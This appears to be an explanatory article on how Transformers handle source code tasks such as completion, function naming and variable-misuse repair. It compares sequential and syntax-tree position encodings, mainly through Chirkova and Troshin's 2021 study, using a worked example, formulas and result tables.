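# Transformers on code tasks: evidence on code completion, function naming and bug fixing

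## The three tasks, the syntax tree and the Transformer

A Transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, usually pieces of text, and computes for each one a vector (a list of numbers) that mixes in information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Researchers soon used it for most other work on text, and from about 2019 they began to train Transformers on source code. Today's coding assistants use related but much larger models.

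Programmers write code as text and choose names that mean something to human readers, but code also follows an exact grammar, so a parser can unambiguously turn any valid program into a syntax tree. No parser can do this reliably for English. Researchers can therefore train a network on the program as plain text or give it the tree as well. *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code* (Chirkova and Troshin, 2021) compares the main ways of giving a Transformer the tree on three tasks: completing code, naming functions and fixing one kind of bug. Earlier papers had mostly proposed one method each and tested it on different tasks, which made their results hard to compare.

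### One function, three tasks

All three tasks fit on a function of four lines:

```python
def total_length(xs, ys):
    n = len(xs)
    m = len(xs)
    return n + m
```

The function should return the combined length of two lists, but the third line mistakenly measures `xs` again instead of `ys`. Python raises no error, but given a list of two items and a list of one, the function returns 4 instead of 3.

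In code completion, a model predicts the next or missing piece of a program from the surrounding code. If the programmer has just typed `m = len(`, the model ranks the possible next tokens, and a good model ranks `ys` first. *Code Prediction by Feeding Trees to Transformers* (Kim, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the version of the task in which the model receives only the code before the cursor. To test a model, the tester cuts off a finished file at some point and treats whatever the programmer typed next as the right answer. That answer is `ys` in the corrected copy of the function but `xs` in the buggy copy, where a model would get a lower score for suggesting the sensible variable.

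For function naming, the tester hides the name `total_length`, gives the model the rest of the function and asks for the name. Chirkova and Troshin split names at underscores and capital letters, so the model has to produce `total` and then `length`. Function names in their data averaged 2.42 words for Python and 2.22 for JavaScript.

The bug in the third line is a variable misuse, which means the code uses an existing variable where it should use a different one. *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) defined the task, and its model found such bugs in mature open-source projects. Copying and pasting is a common cause. *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair* (Vasic, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from real code, where a programmer copied a line that stored `object_name`, changed the destination, and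 forgot to change the variable to `subject_name`.

Allamanis and colleagues blanked out one variable at a time and had a model choose the right one from those available at that point. To check a whole function, a user has to repeat this for every variable and decide how confident a prediction must be to count as a bug report. Vasic and colleagues found that the blank was always on the bug in training, but in use most blanks are elsewhere in the function and the bug is still visible. This mismatch lowered accuracy by between 4% and 14%.

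Their alternative, which Chirkova and Troshin also use, is a model with two pointers. A pointer is a set of probabilities over the positions in the input, and the model's answer is the most probable position. The first pointer locates the bug, or picks an extra position that stands for "no bug". The second picks a place from which to copy the right variable. On `total_length`, the first should point to the `xs` in the third line and the second to the `ys` in the first line. If the function contained more than one `ys`, any of them would count as correct. Almost all the training bugs for this task are artificial. Chirkova and Troshin made them by putting a wrong variable in a random position in real functions. They used each function up to six times, three with a planted bug and three without.

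### Measuring the answers

Completion models return a ranked list, and the usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each of N predictions, take the rank of the true token in the list, and average one over the rank:

```
MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/rank_i
```

Kim and colleagues give a score of zero when the true token is outside the top ten, as do Chirkova and Troshin. Suppose a model makes three predictions and ranks the true token first, second and outside the top ten. The scores are 1, 1/2 and 0, so the MRR is 1.5/3 = 0.5. Only one of the three first guesses was right, so an MRR of 0.5 does not mean that half of them were. A model that always ranked the true token second would also score 0.5.

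Kim and colleagues list the ranks for a fragment of real Python with eleven tokens to predict. Their best model ranked the correct token first for seven of them, fourth for one and fifth for another, and missed two, for an MRR of 0.68. The two misses were `ip` and `chain`, both names of variables that the programmer was creating at that point.

For function naming, Chirkova and Troshin compare the words of the predicted name with the words of the real one. Precision (P) is the share of predicted words that are correct, recall (R) is the share of real words that the model found, and the word F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). If a model predicts `get_length` for `total_length`, one of its two words is correct and it has found one of the two real words, so P, R and F1 are all 0.5. The final score is the average F1 over all functions.

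F1 is a rough measure. Predicting just `length` scores 0.67, better than `get_length`, which misses the same word and adds a wrong one. `sum_sizes` scores zero, although many programmers would accept it, and `length_total` gets full marks because the formula ignores word order. Allamanis and colleagues, who predicted variable names, also reported exact match, a stricter measure that gives the share of outputs identical to the reference answer.

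Joint accuracy, the measure for variable misuse, is the share of buggy functions in which the model finds both the bug and the correct variable. If a model locates the bug in three functions out of four and picks the right variable in three out of four, its joint accuracy could be only 50%, since the two failures may fall on different functions. Chirkova and Troshin also measured bug location and variable choice separately and report that all three numbers moved closely together. Joint accuracy leaves out false alarms, because it covers only functions that contain a bug. A tool made useless by flagging every correct function too could therefore score well on it.

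Models that write out a whole corrected program can also be scored by test-passing rate, the share of outputs that pass a set of tests. Vasic and colleagues mention several collections of bugs built for this, including Defects4J, in which test cases define what each program should do. In the running example, suppose a model changes the `xs` in the second line to `ys` and leaves the third line alone. The function now computes `len(ys)` plus `len(xs)`, which is the right total, so it passes any test of its result. But it fails on both joint accuracy and exact match, because the tester planted the bug in the third line. Allamanis and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since they count only the original variable as correct, though in practice several could be.

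Tests have the opposite weakness. If every test happens to use two lists of equal length, the buggy function passes them all.

### From text to tree

The simplest way to give a program to a network is as a sequence of tokens, the smallest units of the language. Leaving aside line breaks and indentation, the function has 24:

```
def total_length ( xs , ys ) : n = len ( xs ) m = len ( xs ) return n + m
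```

A parser goes a step further and builds the abstract syntax tree (AST). Every node of the tree has a type, which names a construct of the language, such as `Assign` for an assignment or `Call` for a function call. Some nodes also have a value, such as the name of a variable. Here is the tree for the function, slightly simplified, with each node's children indented beneath it:

```
 1  FunctionDef         total_length
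 2    arguments
 3      NameParam       xs
 4      NameParam       ys
 5    Assign
 6      NameStore       n
 7      Call
 8        NameLoad      len
 9        NameLoad      xs
10    Assign
11      NameStore       m
12      Call
13        NameLoad      len
14        NameLoad      xs
15    Return
16      BinOpAdd
17        NameLoad      n
18        NameLoad      m
```

The left column of words holds the types and the right column the values. Eleven of the 18 nodes have a value. The tree omits the brackets, commas and equals signs because its nesting already shows the structure they mark. The types also state what the text leaves implicit, with `NameStore` marking a variable that receives a value and `NameLoad` one that the program reads. These type names come from Python150k, a collection of Python programs from the Zurich research group ETH SRI. Current versions of Python use slightly different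 labels. In the Python documentation's *ast* page, for instance, a variable is a `Name` node with a separate mark for loading or storing. Python150k and its JavaScript counterpart, JavaScript150k, also from ETH SRI, each contain 150,000 files from GitHub with their trees, 100,000 for training and 50,000 for evaluation. Both still include duplicate files, which can inflate scores.

A Transformer takes a sequence, so researchers have to flatten the tree. They usually do this in depth-first order, starting at the root and, after each node, visiting its first child and everything below that child before the next child. The numbers above follow this order, so reading the listing from top to bottom gives the flattened sequence.

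Flattening the tree into a list loses the distance between nodes in the tree. Nodes 8 and 9 are neighbours in the list and also close in the tree, where they are the two children of one call. Nodes 9 and 10 are also neighbours in the list, but in the tree the path from 9 to 10 goes three steps up and one step down, from one statement into the next.

Some nodes have no value. Chirkova and Troshin give them a filler that means "empty", so that every item in the sequence is a pair of a type and a value. Kim and colleagues instead move each value into its own child node. This would increase the example from 18 nodes to 29, and it increased the average tree in their data from 623 nodes to 952, which makes the network slower. Chirkova and Troshin also decided against dropping the types, because that discards information.

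For completion on a tree, the model predicts the next node instead of the next token. For `m = len(`, it receives nodes 1 to 13 and has to produce node 14, which has the type `NameLoad` and, in the corrected function, the value `ys`. Kim and colleagues warn that scores from the two formats are not directly comparable. In the last line, `return n + m`, for example, a token model has to predict `n` straight after `return`, while a tree model has already received node 16, which marks the addition, and can use it as a hint.

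A half-typed program may have no syntax tree at all. Python's parser rejects `m = len(`, for example, because the bracket is still open. In *Learning to Extend Program Graphs to Work-in-Progress Code*, Li, Maddison and Tarlow (2021) point out that code is broken or incomplete most of the time people are working on it, and that the analyses that supply structure may then be undefined. Kim and colleagues, like Chirkova and Troshin, parse finished files and cut the list of nodes short, so their completion results assume a partial tree that an editor would have to reconstruct some other way.

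### Self-attention

Inside the Transformer, each item of the sequence starts as a vector that the network has learned for it in training. Self-attention is the operation that lets items exchange information. From the vector of each item i, the network computes three new vectors by multiplying it with three learned matrices: a query q, a key k and a value v. (This "value" has nothing to do with the values in a syntax tree; the two fields happened to pick the same word.) Then, with d as the length of the query and key vectors:

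```
score(i, j)  = (q_i · k_j) / √d
weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_l exp(score(i, l))
z_i          = Σ_j weight(i, j) × v_j
```

The first line scores how well the query of item i matches the key of item j. The second line applies the softmax function, which turns the scores for item i into positive weights that add up to 1. The third line averages all the value vectors using those weights to give z_i, the new vector for item i.

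As a made-up example, suppose the model is at the open bracket in `m = len(` and the scores are 2 for `ys`, 1 for `xs` and 0 for `n`, ignoring all other tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two-thirds of the information in the new vector at the bracket then comes from `ys`, which would help the model predict `ys` next.

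Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. With long vectors, the products q · k tend to be large, and softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one item, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would make training hard. They also run several attention operations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices, and join the results. A full Transformer stacks layers of attention, each followed by a small ordinary network. Chirkova and Troshin's Transformers have six layers, and six or eight heads depending on the task.

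Each attention head scores every item against every item, including itself, so the 24 tokens of the example need 576 scores per head, and a program twice as long needs four times as many. This is one reason Chirkova and Troshin limited functions to 250 nodes and, for completion, split whole files into chunks of at most 500 nodes.

The three formulas don't depend on an item's position, so shuffling the input only shuffles the output vectors in the same way. Chirkova and Troshin describe the input to plain self-attention as an "unordered bag". In the running example, the `xs` in the second line and the `xs` in the third line are the same token, so they start with the same vector, produce the same query and end up with the same output, however many layers the network has. A pointer could therefore never score one higher than the other. Using the tree's nodes as input doesn't help, because nodes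 9 and 14 are both a `NameLoad` with the value `xs`.

So the network needs to receive the order of the items separately. Vaswani and colleagues add to each item's starting vector a second vector that depends only on its position. They built these position vectors from sine and cosine waves, and found that learned vectors gave nearly identical results. Later designs include distances in the sequence or the tree when calculating attention scores.

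The three tasks also need different arrangements of the layers. Finding a misused variable suits an encoder, in which each item can draw on all the items before and after it. One clue in the example is that the function takes `ys` but never uses it, which is only apparent from the whole function.

Completion needs a decoder, which sets the scores for all later items to minus infinity before the softmax. Their weights are then zero, and each position draws only on what came before. Without this mask, the answer would leak into the prediction during training. The mask also gives some information about order on its own, because the two uses of `xs` now draw on different sets of items. This may be why Kim and colleagues could leave positional vectors out of their completion models, after early trials suggested that the vectors hurt more than they helped.

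Function naming uses both an encoder, which processes the function, and a decoder, which then generates `total` and `length` in turn. At each step the decoder uses the words it has already produced and, through a second kind of attention, the encoder's output. In this attention, the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder.

### Why structure might help

One reason to add structure is that it reduces what a model has to learn. A Transformer trained on plain tokens has to learn from examples that the bracket after `len` closes before the next statement begins, or that `xs` in the third line is the same variable as `xs` in the first. A parser or compiler can supply such facts exactly and with very little computation. Allamanis and colleagues argued that a model given these facts as input should need less training data and a smaller network, and they noted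 that methods borrowed from ordinary text often ignored links between distant uses of the same variable. *Global Relational Models of Source Code* (Hellendoorn, Singh and Bieber, 2020) frames the argument in terms of inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some patterns over others. Structure steers a model towards relations that matter in programs, so what it learns should carry over better to new code. Some evidence for this predates Transformers. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier completion system that used trees and no neural network, yet beat neural networks trained on token sequences.

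The argument for using the syntax tree is weaker for Transformers than for the recurrent networks that came before them. Recurrent networks read a program one token at a time and tend to lose track of distant tokens, whereas self-attention connects any two tokens in a single step, so a Transformer might learn much of the structure without being given the tree. Chirkova and Troshin also noted that almost all the earlier papers had compared their tree-based designs with the basic Transformer of 2017, although a better way of handling plain sequence order was already in common use. A gain over the basic version therefore did not show whether the tree was needed.

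## How program structure is put into attention

The mechanisms in this section supply the information about position that plain self-attention lacks. Some add it to the vectors before attention starts, some change the attention score of each pair, and one puts a different kind of network between the attention layers. "Position" can mean a place in the flattened list of nodes or a place in the tree.

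Two nodes from `total_length` illustrate the differences. Node 14 is the mistaken `xs` in `m = len(xs)`, and node 9 is the `xs` in the line above. They are five places apart in the list. In the tree, the path from node 14 to node 9 goes up three steps, through `Call` and `Assign` to `FunctionDef`, and then down three.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query of node 14 is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the key of node 9 is (1, 1, 3, 0). Their dot product is 3, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 1.5. If the exponentials of the other 17 nodes' scores add up to 40, softmax gives node 9 a weight of 4.48/44.48, or about 10%.

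### Adding position to the input

The simplest mechanism is the sequential positional embedding, the learned version of the original Transformer's position vectors. With x_i as the starting vector of node i and p_i as the learned vector for its place in the list:

```
x̂_i = x_i + p_i
```

The query of node 14 now comes from x_14 + p_14 and the key of node 9 from x_9 + p_9, so their product has four parts: content with content (the 3 above), content with position, position with content, and position with position. Only the last part can express "five places back" regardless of what the nodes are, and it does so through the product of p_14 and p_9. Nodes 15 and 10 are also five places apart, but the network has to learn that relation again from p_15 and p_10. Li (2026) points out in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that a learned table does not tie neighbouring positions together and has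 no reliable entry for places beyond those seen in training.

In 2019 Shiv and Quirk, in *Novel positional encodings to enable tree-based transformers*, replaced the place in the list with the path from the root. Node 14 is the second child of a second child of the root's third child, so its path is 3, 2, 2. They write each step as a one-hot block, a row of zeros with a single 1 at the child's number, and join the blocks with the latest step first. With at most four children and four levels, this gives:

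```
node 14   path 3, 2, 2    0100 0100 0010 0000
node  9   path 2, 2, 2    0100 0100 0100 0000
node 12   path 3, 2       0100 0010 0000 0000
root      no steps        0000 0000 0000 0000
```

The encoding works like a stack. Deleting the first block of node 14 and adding a block of zeros at the end gives its parent, node 12. Putting a child's block at the front and dropping the last block gives that child. Each of these moves is a matrix multiplication plus, at most, a fixed vector, so a layer can learn to compute the position of any node's parent or first sibling from the node's own position. Shiv and Quirk designed the encoding this way because the sine and cosine vectors of the original Transformer have the same property for sequences, where one fixed matrix turns the vector for any position into the vector for the position five places later.

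The encoding then multiplies the blocks by 1, p, p² and so on, where p is a learned number between −1 and 1. Nodes 14 and 9 differ only in the third block, which is multiplied by p². At p = 0.9 this factor is 0.81 and the two nodes remain easy to tell apart, but at p = 0.5 it is 0.25 and they look nearly the same. The full encoding joins several copies, each with its own p.

Shiv and Quirk also converted every tree to a binary one, in which a node's left child is its original first child and its right child is its next sibling. This lengthens the path from the root to node 14 from three steps to seven, and each further statement in a function adds another step. In *Learning Program Representations with a Tree-Structured Transformer*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected that the conversion drastically changes the tree's structure. They designed a network that keeps the original tree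 and passes information between siblings, parents and children, first up to the root and then back down.

Chirkova and Troshin avoided the conversion by setting a maximum number of children and giving all later children the last slot. With a limit of eight, which worked best on Python variable misuse, two statements near the end of a long function can share an encoding. There is also a trade-off with p, because a wider and deeper encoding leaves room for fewer copies in the 512 numbers available. At a width of 16, a depth of 8 leaves room for four copies and a depth of 32 for only one.

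### Changing the score of a pair

Sequential relative attention, which Shaw and colleagues introduced for ordinary text in 2018, leaves the input alone. The network learns vectors e for each distance and adds them to the keys and values inside the attention calculation:

```
score(i, j) = q_i · (k_j + e_key(i−j)) / √d
z_i         = Σ_j weight(i, j) × (v_j + e_value(i−j))
```

The distance between nodes 14 and 9 is 5. If the key vector for that distance is (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5), its dot product with the query of node 14 is 1, so the score rises from 1.5 to (3 + 1)/2 = 2. With the other scores unchanged, the weight of node 9 rises from 10% to 16%. Every other pair at this distance, such as nodes 15 and 10, uses the same vector, so the model doesn't have to learn each pair of positions separately.

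The vector is multiplied by the query, so its effect depends on which node is attending. For a node with the query (0, 1, 0, 0), the same distance vector would add nothing. One kind of node can thus attend more to its immediate neighbour, and another to a node five places back.

All distances beyond some maximum share one vector. When the maximum is 8, the parameter `ys` (node 4), ten places before node 14, gets the same vector as `xs` (node 3), so the network has to distinguish them by their names.

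Tree relative attention, from Kim and colleagues, counts steps in the tree instead. They describe the path between two nodes only by its number of steps up and steps down, written U³D³ for nodes 14 and 9. The network learns one number r for each such combination, and multiplies the score by it. Chirkova and Troshin got better results in early trials by adding r:

```
product form:  score(i, j) = r(up, down) × (q_i · k_j) / √d
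sum form:      score(i, j) = r(up, down) + (q_i · k_j) / √d
```

If r for U³D³ is 1.2, the product form raises the score from 1.5 to 1.8 and the weight from 10% to 13%. In the sum form, r = 0.3 has the same effect. The two forms differ when the content score is negative. The product form turns a score of −1.5 into −1.8, so an r meant to strengthen the relation weakens it. In the sum form, r = 0.3 strengthens the relation whatever the sign of the content score, because it multiplies the node's weight by e^0.3, or about 1.35, before softmax normalises the weights.

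The number of steps up and down the tree doesn't capture the order of siblings. Swapping the second and third lines of `total_length` leaves the number of steps between any two nodes unchanged. A model with tree relative attention alone therefore has no information about which `len(xs)` came first, though that order is the main clue that the later call is the wrong one. The two lines differ only in the names `n` and `m`.

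GREAT, short for Graph Relational Embedding Attention Transformer, is a model by Hellendoorn and colleagues that uses neither distance nor path length. It starts from a graph whose edges have types, such as "next token", "next statement in the control flow" or "data flows from here to there". Each type has a learned vector, which the network reduces to one number b for the pair and adds to every entry of the query:

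```
score(i, j) = (q_i + b_ij) · k_j / √d
```

Suppose a data-flow edge joins the two uses of `xs` and b is 0.2. The query becomes (1.2, 2.2, 0.2, 1.2), its product with the key is 4, and the score is 2. If several edges join the same pair, b is the sum of their numbers. If no edge joins the pair, b is zero and the score doesn't change. Most pairs in a typical program have no edge, so GREAT changes few scores, whereas tree relative attention can change almost all of them. GREAT's edges can represent facts that no syntax tree contains, such as which assignment a variable's value came from.

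### Alternating attention with message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) sends information only along the edges of a graph. In the gated version that Hellendoorn and colleagues used, each step has three parts. Every node turns its current vector h into a message, with a separate learned matrix for each edge type. Each node then adds up the messages that reach it. Finally a small recurrent network, the GRU, combines the sum with the node's old vector:

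```
message along an edge of type k from u:   m = W_k h_u + c_k
total at v:                               m_v = Σ m over all edges into v
update:                                   h_v = GRU(m_v, h_v)
```

Information travels one edge per step. If it can go both ways along tree edges, information from node 9 takes six steps to reach node 14. Adding edges between neighbours in the flattened list cuts this to three (9 to 10, then 12, then 14). Distant parts of a long program are still many steps apart, and each extra step adds to training time.

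Hellendoorn and colleagues alternated message-passing (GNN) layers with Transformer or recurrent layers and called the result a sandwich. Chirkova and Troshin tested the Transformer version, with four message-passing steps in each GNN layer. In this form it can't do code completion, because its message passing, unlike its attention, has no mask to stop information from flowing from later nodes to earlier ones.

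### Five mechanisms on the same data

Chirkova and Troshin reimplemented sequential positional embeddings, sequential relative attention, tree positional encodings, tree relative attention and the GNN sandwich in one framework. They left out GREAT because they considered it similar to tree relative attention. All five models receive the same flattened syntax tree, so even the sequential ones get node types.

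The researchers took Python150k and JavaScript150k, removed duplicate files and functions, and made a new split by GitHub username, so that no repository had files in both the training and the test set. About 60% went to training, 7% to validation and 33% to testing. For variable misuse, this left 417,000 Python and 202,000 JavaScript functions to train on. Every model had the same limits of 250 nodes per function and 500 per completion chunk. All had six layers except the sandwich model, which had twelve for variable misuse. The researchers used the validation set to tune each mechanism's own settings separately for every task and language, then trained every final model three times.

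These average test scores, in percent, are joint accuracy for misuse, F1 for naming, and MRR for predicting the value and type of the next node in completion.

| Mechanism | Misuse, Python | Misuse, JS | Naming, Python | Naming, JS | Values, Python | Values, JS | Types, Python | Types, JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential positional embeddings | 74.38 | 55.12 | 33.79 | 23.11 | 53.50 | 62.70 | 88.90 | 89.59 |
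| Sequential relative attention | 81.42 | 76.52 | 35.49 | 24.67 | 54.53 | 64.11 | 89.22 | 90.14 |
| Tree positional encodings | 74.65 | 61.29 | 34.95 | 24.45 | 53.82 | 62.70 | 88.96 | 89.71 |
| Tree relative attention | 71.33 | 65.17 | 35.19 | 24.24 | 54.00 | 63.39 | 91.36 | 91.20 |
| GNN sandwich | 80.23 | 72.58 | 35.40 | 23.57 | – | – | – | – |

Sequential relative attention scores highest in every column except the two for node types. Its lead is large on variable misuse but mostly within the noise on function naming, where standard deviations run from 0.1 to 0.5 points and the best four Python scores lie within 0.54 points of each other.

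The JavaScript misuse results show how much the choice of baseline mattered in the earlier papers. Tree relative attention beats sequential positional embeddings by ten points but loses by eleven to sequential relative attention, which doesn't use tree distance. The first comparison alone would make the evidence for using the tree look stronger than it is.

Tree relative attention is best at predicting node types, by 2.1 points in Python and 1.1 in JavaScript. Chirkova and Troshin explain that it makes a node's parent and siblings easy to find, and these largely determine which construct can come next. Kim and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern when they compared it with a Transformer that had no position information. MRR rose from 87.3 to 91.9 for types, but only from 58.0 to 58.8 for values.

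Its poor result on misuse probably comes in part from ignoring the order of siblings. Adding sequential relative attention to the same model raised its Python score from 71.33 to 81.58. Tree positional encodings include sibling order but also did badly on misuse, and the researchers concluded that structure helps more inside the attention calculation than in the input vectors.

In tuning, the best maximum distance for variable misuse was 8 in both languages, the smallest value tried. For function naming it was 250, the length of the longest function. Spotting a wrong variable seems to depend mostly on precise order among nearby nodes, while a name has to summarize the whole function.

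Chirkova and Troshin also combined sequential relative attention with each of the other mechanisms. The gains were small:

- On Python misuse, adding the GNN sandwich raised joint accuracy from 81.42 to 82.00, about one standard deviation. On JavaScript it lowered the score from 76.52 to 75.33. In both languages the combination was clearly ahead for the first half of training and then lost its lead.
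- In completion, adding tree relative attention raised the MRR for values from 54.53 to 54.91 in Python and from 64.11 to 64.79 in JavaScript. The standard deviation is only 0.1, so these gains are real, though a programmer would hardly notice them.
- In function naming no combination helped significantly, and the sandwich cost two to three points.

Adding sequential positional embeddings made every score worse, by more than three points on JavaScript misuse. The relative vectors already gave the network the token order.

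### Costs, and why the tree gets only one number

For Python variable misuse, the researchers measured what each mechanism costs in training time on one GPU, in preprocessing and in extra data to store:

| Mechanism | Training, hours per epoch | Preprocessing, ms per function | Extra training data, GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential positional embeddings | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sequential relative attention | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
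| Tree positional encodings | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Tree relative attention | 3.9 | 16.7 | 18 |
| GNN sandwich | 7.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

The Python misuse models trained for 25 epochs, or passes through the training data, so one run takes about 68 hours with sequential relative attention, 98 with tree relative attention and 180 with the sandwich. The 18 GB hold the relation between every pair of nodes in each training function. Computing the relations during training would save this space but take longer.

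Sequential relative attention can use a whole vector for each distance because the distances are the same in every function. The 14th and 9th nodes are always five places apart, so one table serves a whole training batch. Tree relative attention uses only one number because the relation between those nodes in the tree differs from function to function, so each function needs its own table.

For example, in a batch of 32 functions with 250 nodes each, every function has 250 × 250 = 62,500 pairs of nodes. For sequences, the whole batch shares one table, so storing a vector of 64 numbers per pair takes 4 million numbers. For trees, each function needs its own table, so even a single number per pair takes 2 million. A vector per pair would take 128 million, or about half a gigabyte at four bytes each, in every layer that has its own vectors.

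Chirkova and Troshin's two relative mechanisms differ both in the kind of distance and in how much the network can learn about each distance. The sequential mechanism uses a vector for each distance, which they see as an advantage, while the tree mechanism uses a single number. No run in their comparison used single numbers for the sequence or vectors for the tree, so the effects of the two differences can't be separated. T5, a Google language model from 2020 described by Li, learns one number for each attention head and range of sequence distances. *Language-Agnostic Representation Learning of Source Code from Structure and Context* (2021) gives each tree distance a full vector, computed with a fixed sine and cosine formula instead of learned.

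### What the comparison leaves open

One of the three limits Chirkova and Troshin name is that they did not split names into subtokens, pieces such as `total` and `length`. Splitting makes the input longer and gives one tree node several subtokens. Sequential relative attention can handle this without change, but the tree mechanisms need a rule for whether the subtokens share their node's path, form a chain below it or are averaged into one vector. Chirkova and Troshin left the effect of splitting on the ranking to a later study.

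Chirkova and Troshin also left out data-flow and control-flow edges, because they were studying syntax and only the sandwich could take such edges easily. This makes their sandwich very different from the original. Hellendoorn and colleagues kept data-flow edges, but by default they dropped the syntax tree from their sandwiches and from GREAT and moved the remaining edges to the program's tokens, which left a graph with a half to a third as many nodes. Chirkova and Troshin kept mainly the tree edges. The 80.23 in the table is therefore a result for message passing over syntax, and we can learn little from it about what data flow adds.

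The third limit is that all models shared one learning rate, batch size and number of epochs per task, because tuning these for each model would have taken too many resources. The researchers think this is acceptable because the mechanisms are small changes to the same network. That is plausible for the four attention models but less so for the sandwich model. With twelve layers, it failed to train properly on function naming, scoring between 3 and 21 on the validation set, while the six-layer version scored 24 in JavaScript and 34 in Python. A different learning rate might have fixed this.

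The size limit also matters, because in a function of 250 nodes most of what a model needs is close by in the list. A tree could be more useful in long files, where two related statements may be thousands of tokens apart but only a few steps apart in the tree. The experiment doesn't test that case, except to some extent in completion, where the chunks stop at 500 nodes.

### Position methods in 2025 and 2026

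Most language models with published designs, including those that write code, now use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE treats the numbers of each query and key as pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the item's place in the sequence. Li derives why this makes the score depend on distance. With R_i as the rotation for place i:

```
score(i, j) = (R_i q_i) · (R_j k_j) / √d = q_i · (R_(j−i) k_j) / √d
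```

Only the difference between the two rotations affects the score. In the running example, the usual formula rotates the two pairs of numbers by 1 and 0.01 radians per place, so the differences from node 14 to node 9 are −5 and −0.05 radians. Rotating the key (1, 1, 3, 0) by these angles gives about (−0.68, 1.24, 3.00, −0.15). Its product with the query is 1.66, and the score drops from 1.5 to 0.83. Nodes 15 and 10 would get the same score if they had the same content as nodes 14 and 9.

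RoPE is thus a relative method, like the winner of the 2021 comparison, but it needs no table of distance vectors and no extra storage for each pair of tokens. During generation, the software can cache the rotated keys of earlier tokens for reuse.

None of the entries from September to November 2026 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of published model designs, lists a position method based on syntax trees. A 33-billion-parameter model for coding agents from October 2026 uses RoPE in all 52 layers. A coding model from Recursive, released the same month, uses RoPE in the 35 layers that attend only to the latest 513 tokens, and no position encoding in the 14 layers that attend to the whole input. Kim and colleagues' completion models also had no position encoding. Inkling 2 Mini, an open model from November 2026, goes back to learned relative-position biases.

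Some research on position in code models has moved to other questions. *An Evaluation of Context Length Extrapolation in Long Code via Positional Embeddings* (2026), for example, compares RoPE and its variants for completing very long code. All of these methods encode position in a sequence.

There appears to be no published rerun of the whole 2021 comparison, with its three tasks and two languages, that includes RoPE. Newer studies cover parts of it. *CSA-Trans* (2024) compares five position encodings on code summarization, where a model writes a short description of a function. It uses BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much the word sequences overlap with those in a reference text. On Java, tree encodings scored 35.76 and sequential ones 35.26. On Python, the scores were 45.50 and 45.49. The paper's own encoding, which a network learns from the tree, beat the sequential one by about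 half a point in both languages. The full model also learns which pairs of nodes attention should connect, and more than 80% of the pairs it picked were neither parent and child nor siblings. This may partly explain why mechanisms built around close relatives in the tree gain so little.

*Seamlessly Integrating Tree-Based Positional Embeddings into Transformer Models for Source Code Representation* (Bartkowiak and Graliński, 2025) adds two learned vectors to each token of CodeBERTa, a small Transformer already trained on code. One represents the token's depth in the tree and the other its position among its siblings. Nodes 9 and 14 would get identical vectors, since both are second children on the fourth level, but the model also keeps its sequential positions. Over three runs, accuracy at guessing hidden tokens rose from 89.72% to 90.29%. Accuracy at recognising pairs of programs that do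 the same thing rose from 91.73% to 91.87%, which is within the spread of up to 0.2 points between runs. In the best version, the model learned how much weight to give each input, and the weights of both tree vectors shrank during training.

Syntax can also go into RoPE itself. *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) tries this on ModernBERT, a Transformer for ordinary text, by using grammatical structure to change either the input vectors or the rotation angles.

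## Which parts of the syntax tree each task relies on

Each node in the flattened tree has a type, a value and a place in the list. To find out which of these each task needs, Chirkova and Troshin removed one at a time (an ablation), trained new models on what was left and compared the test scores. The retraining matters because a model trained on whole trees would score lower on incomplete ones simply from the unfamiliar input.

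All the models use sequential relative attention, the best mechanism in the earlier comparison. For `total_length`, the reduced inputs are:

- Without structure, the network has no position information. It receives the 18 pairs of type and value, such as `NameLoad` with `xs`, as an unordered set, or "bag".
- Without types, it receives only the values, in order: `total_length xs ys n len xs m len xs n m`.
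- Without values, it receives only the types, in order, beginning `FunctionDef arguments NameParam NameParam Assign`.

"Structure" here means only the order of the nodes in the list. The ablation removes that order by removing sequential relative attention, which encodes distance in the list. Any model trained on ordinary source text also has order information. The ablation doesn't measure what paths through the tree would add.

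The scores are again joint accuracy, F1 and MRR for values, in percent:

| Input | Misuse, Python | Misuse, JS | Naming, Python | Naming, JS | Values, Python | Values, JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 81.59 | 75.60 | 35.73 | 24.62 | 54.59 | 64.20 |
| Without structure | 26.81 | 17.25 | 34.80 | 23.40 | 53.10 | 61.53 |
| Without types | 71.55 | 60.33 | 33.60 | 23.09 | 42.01 | 53.40 |
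| Without values | 32.44 | 42.56 | 25.25 | 13.64 | – | – |

Completion has no score without values because the model has to predict the values. The full-tree model scored 76.52 on JavaScript misuse in the earlier comparison and 75.60 here, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A gap of less than a point on misuse therefore means little.

### Why misuse collapses and completion doesn't

Performance on variable misuse in Python drops by 55 points when the order of the nodes is removed. Without order, the pointer can't distinguish the two uses of `xs` in `total_length`. The model can reliably locate a bug only if the wrong variable creates a type-value pair that occurs nowhere else in the function. A bug in an assignment, such as `xs = len(ys)`, would do this because `xs` is otherwise never a `NameStore`.

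The scores without values are harder to understand. Chirkova and Troshin planted each bug by changing the name in one node and, by their description, leaving its type alone. A model with only the types would then be unable to tell the buggy copies from the equally numerous clean ones. Its safest answer would always be "no bug", which gives a joint accuracy of zero. The paper doesn't explain how these models reached 32% in Python and 43% in JavaScript. The planted bugs may have left some trace in the types, in which case variable misuse depends on values even more than the table suggests.

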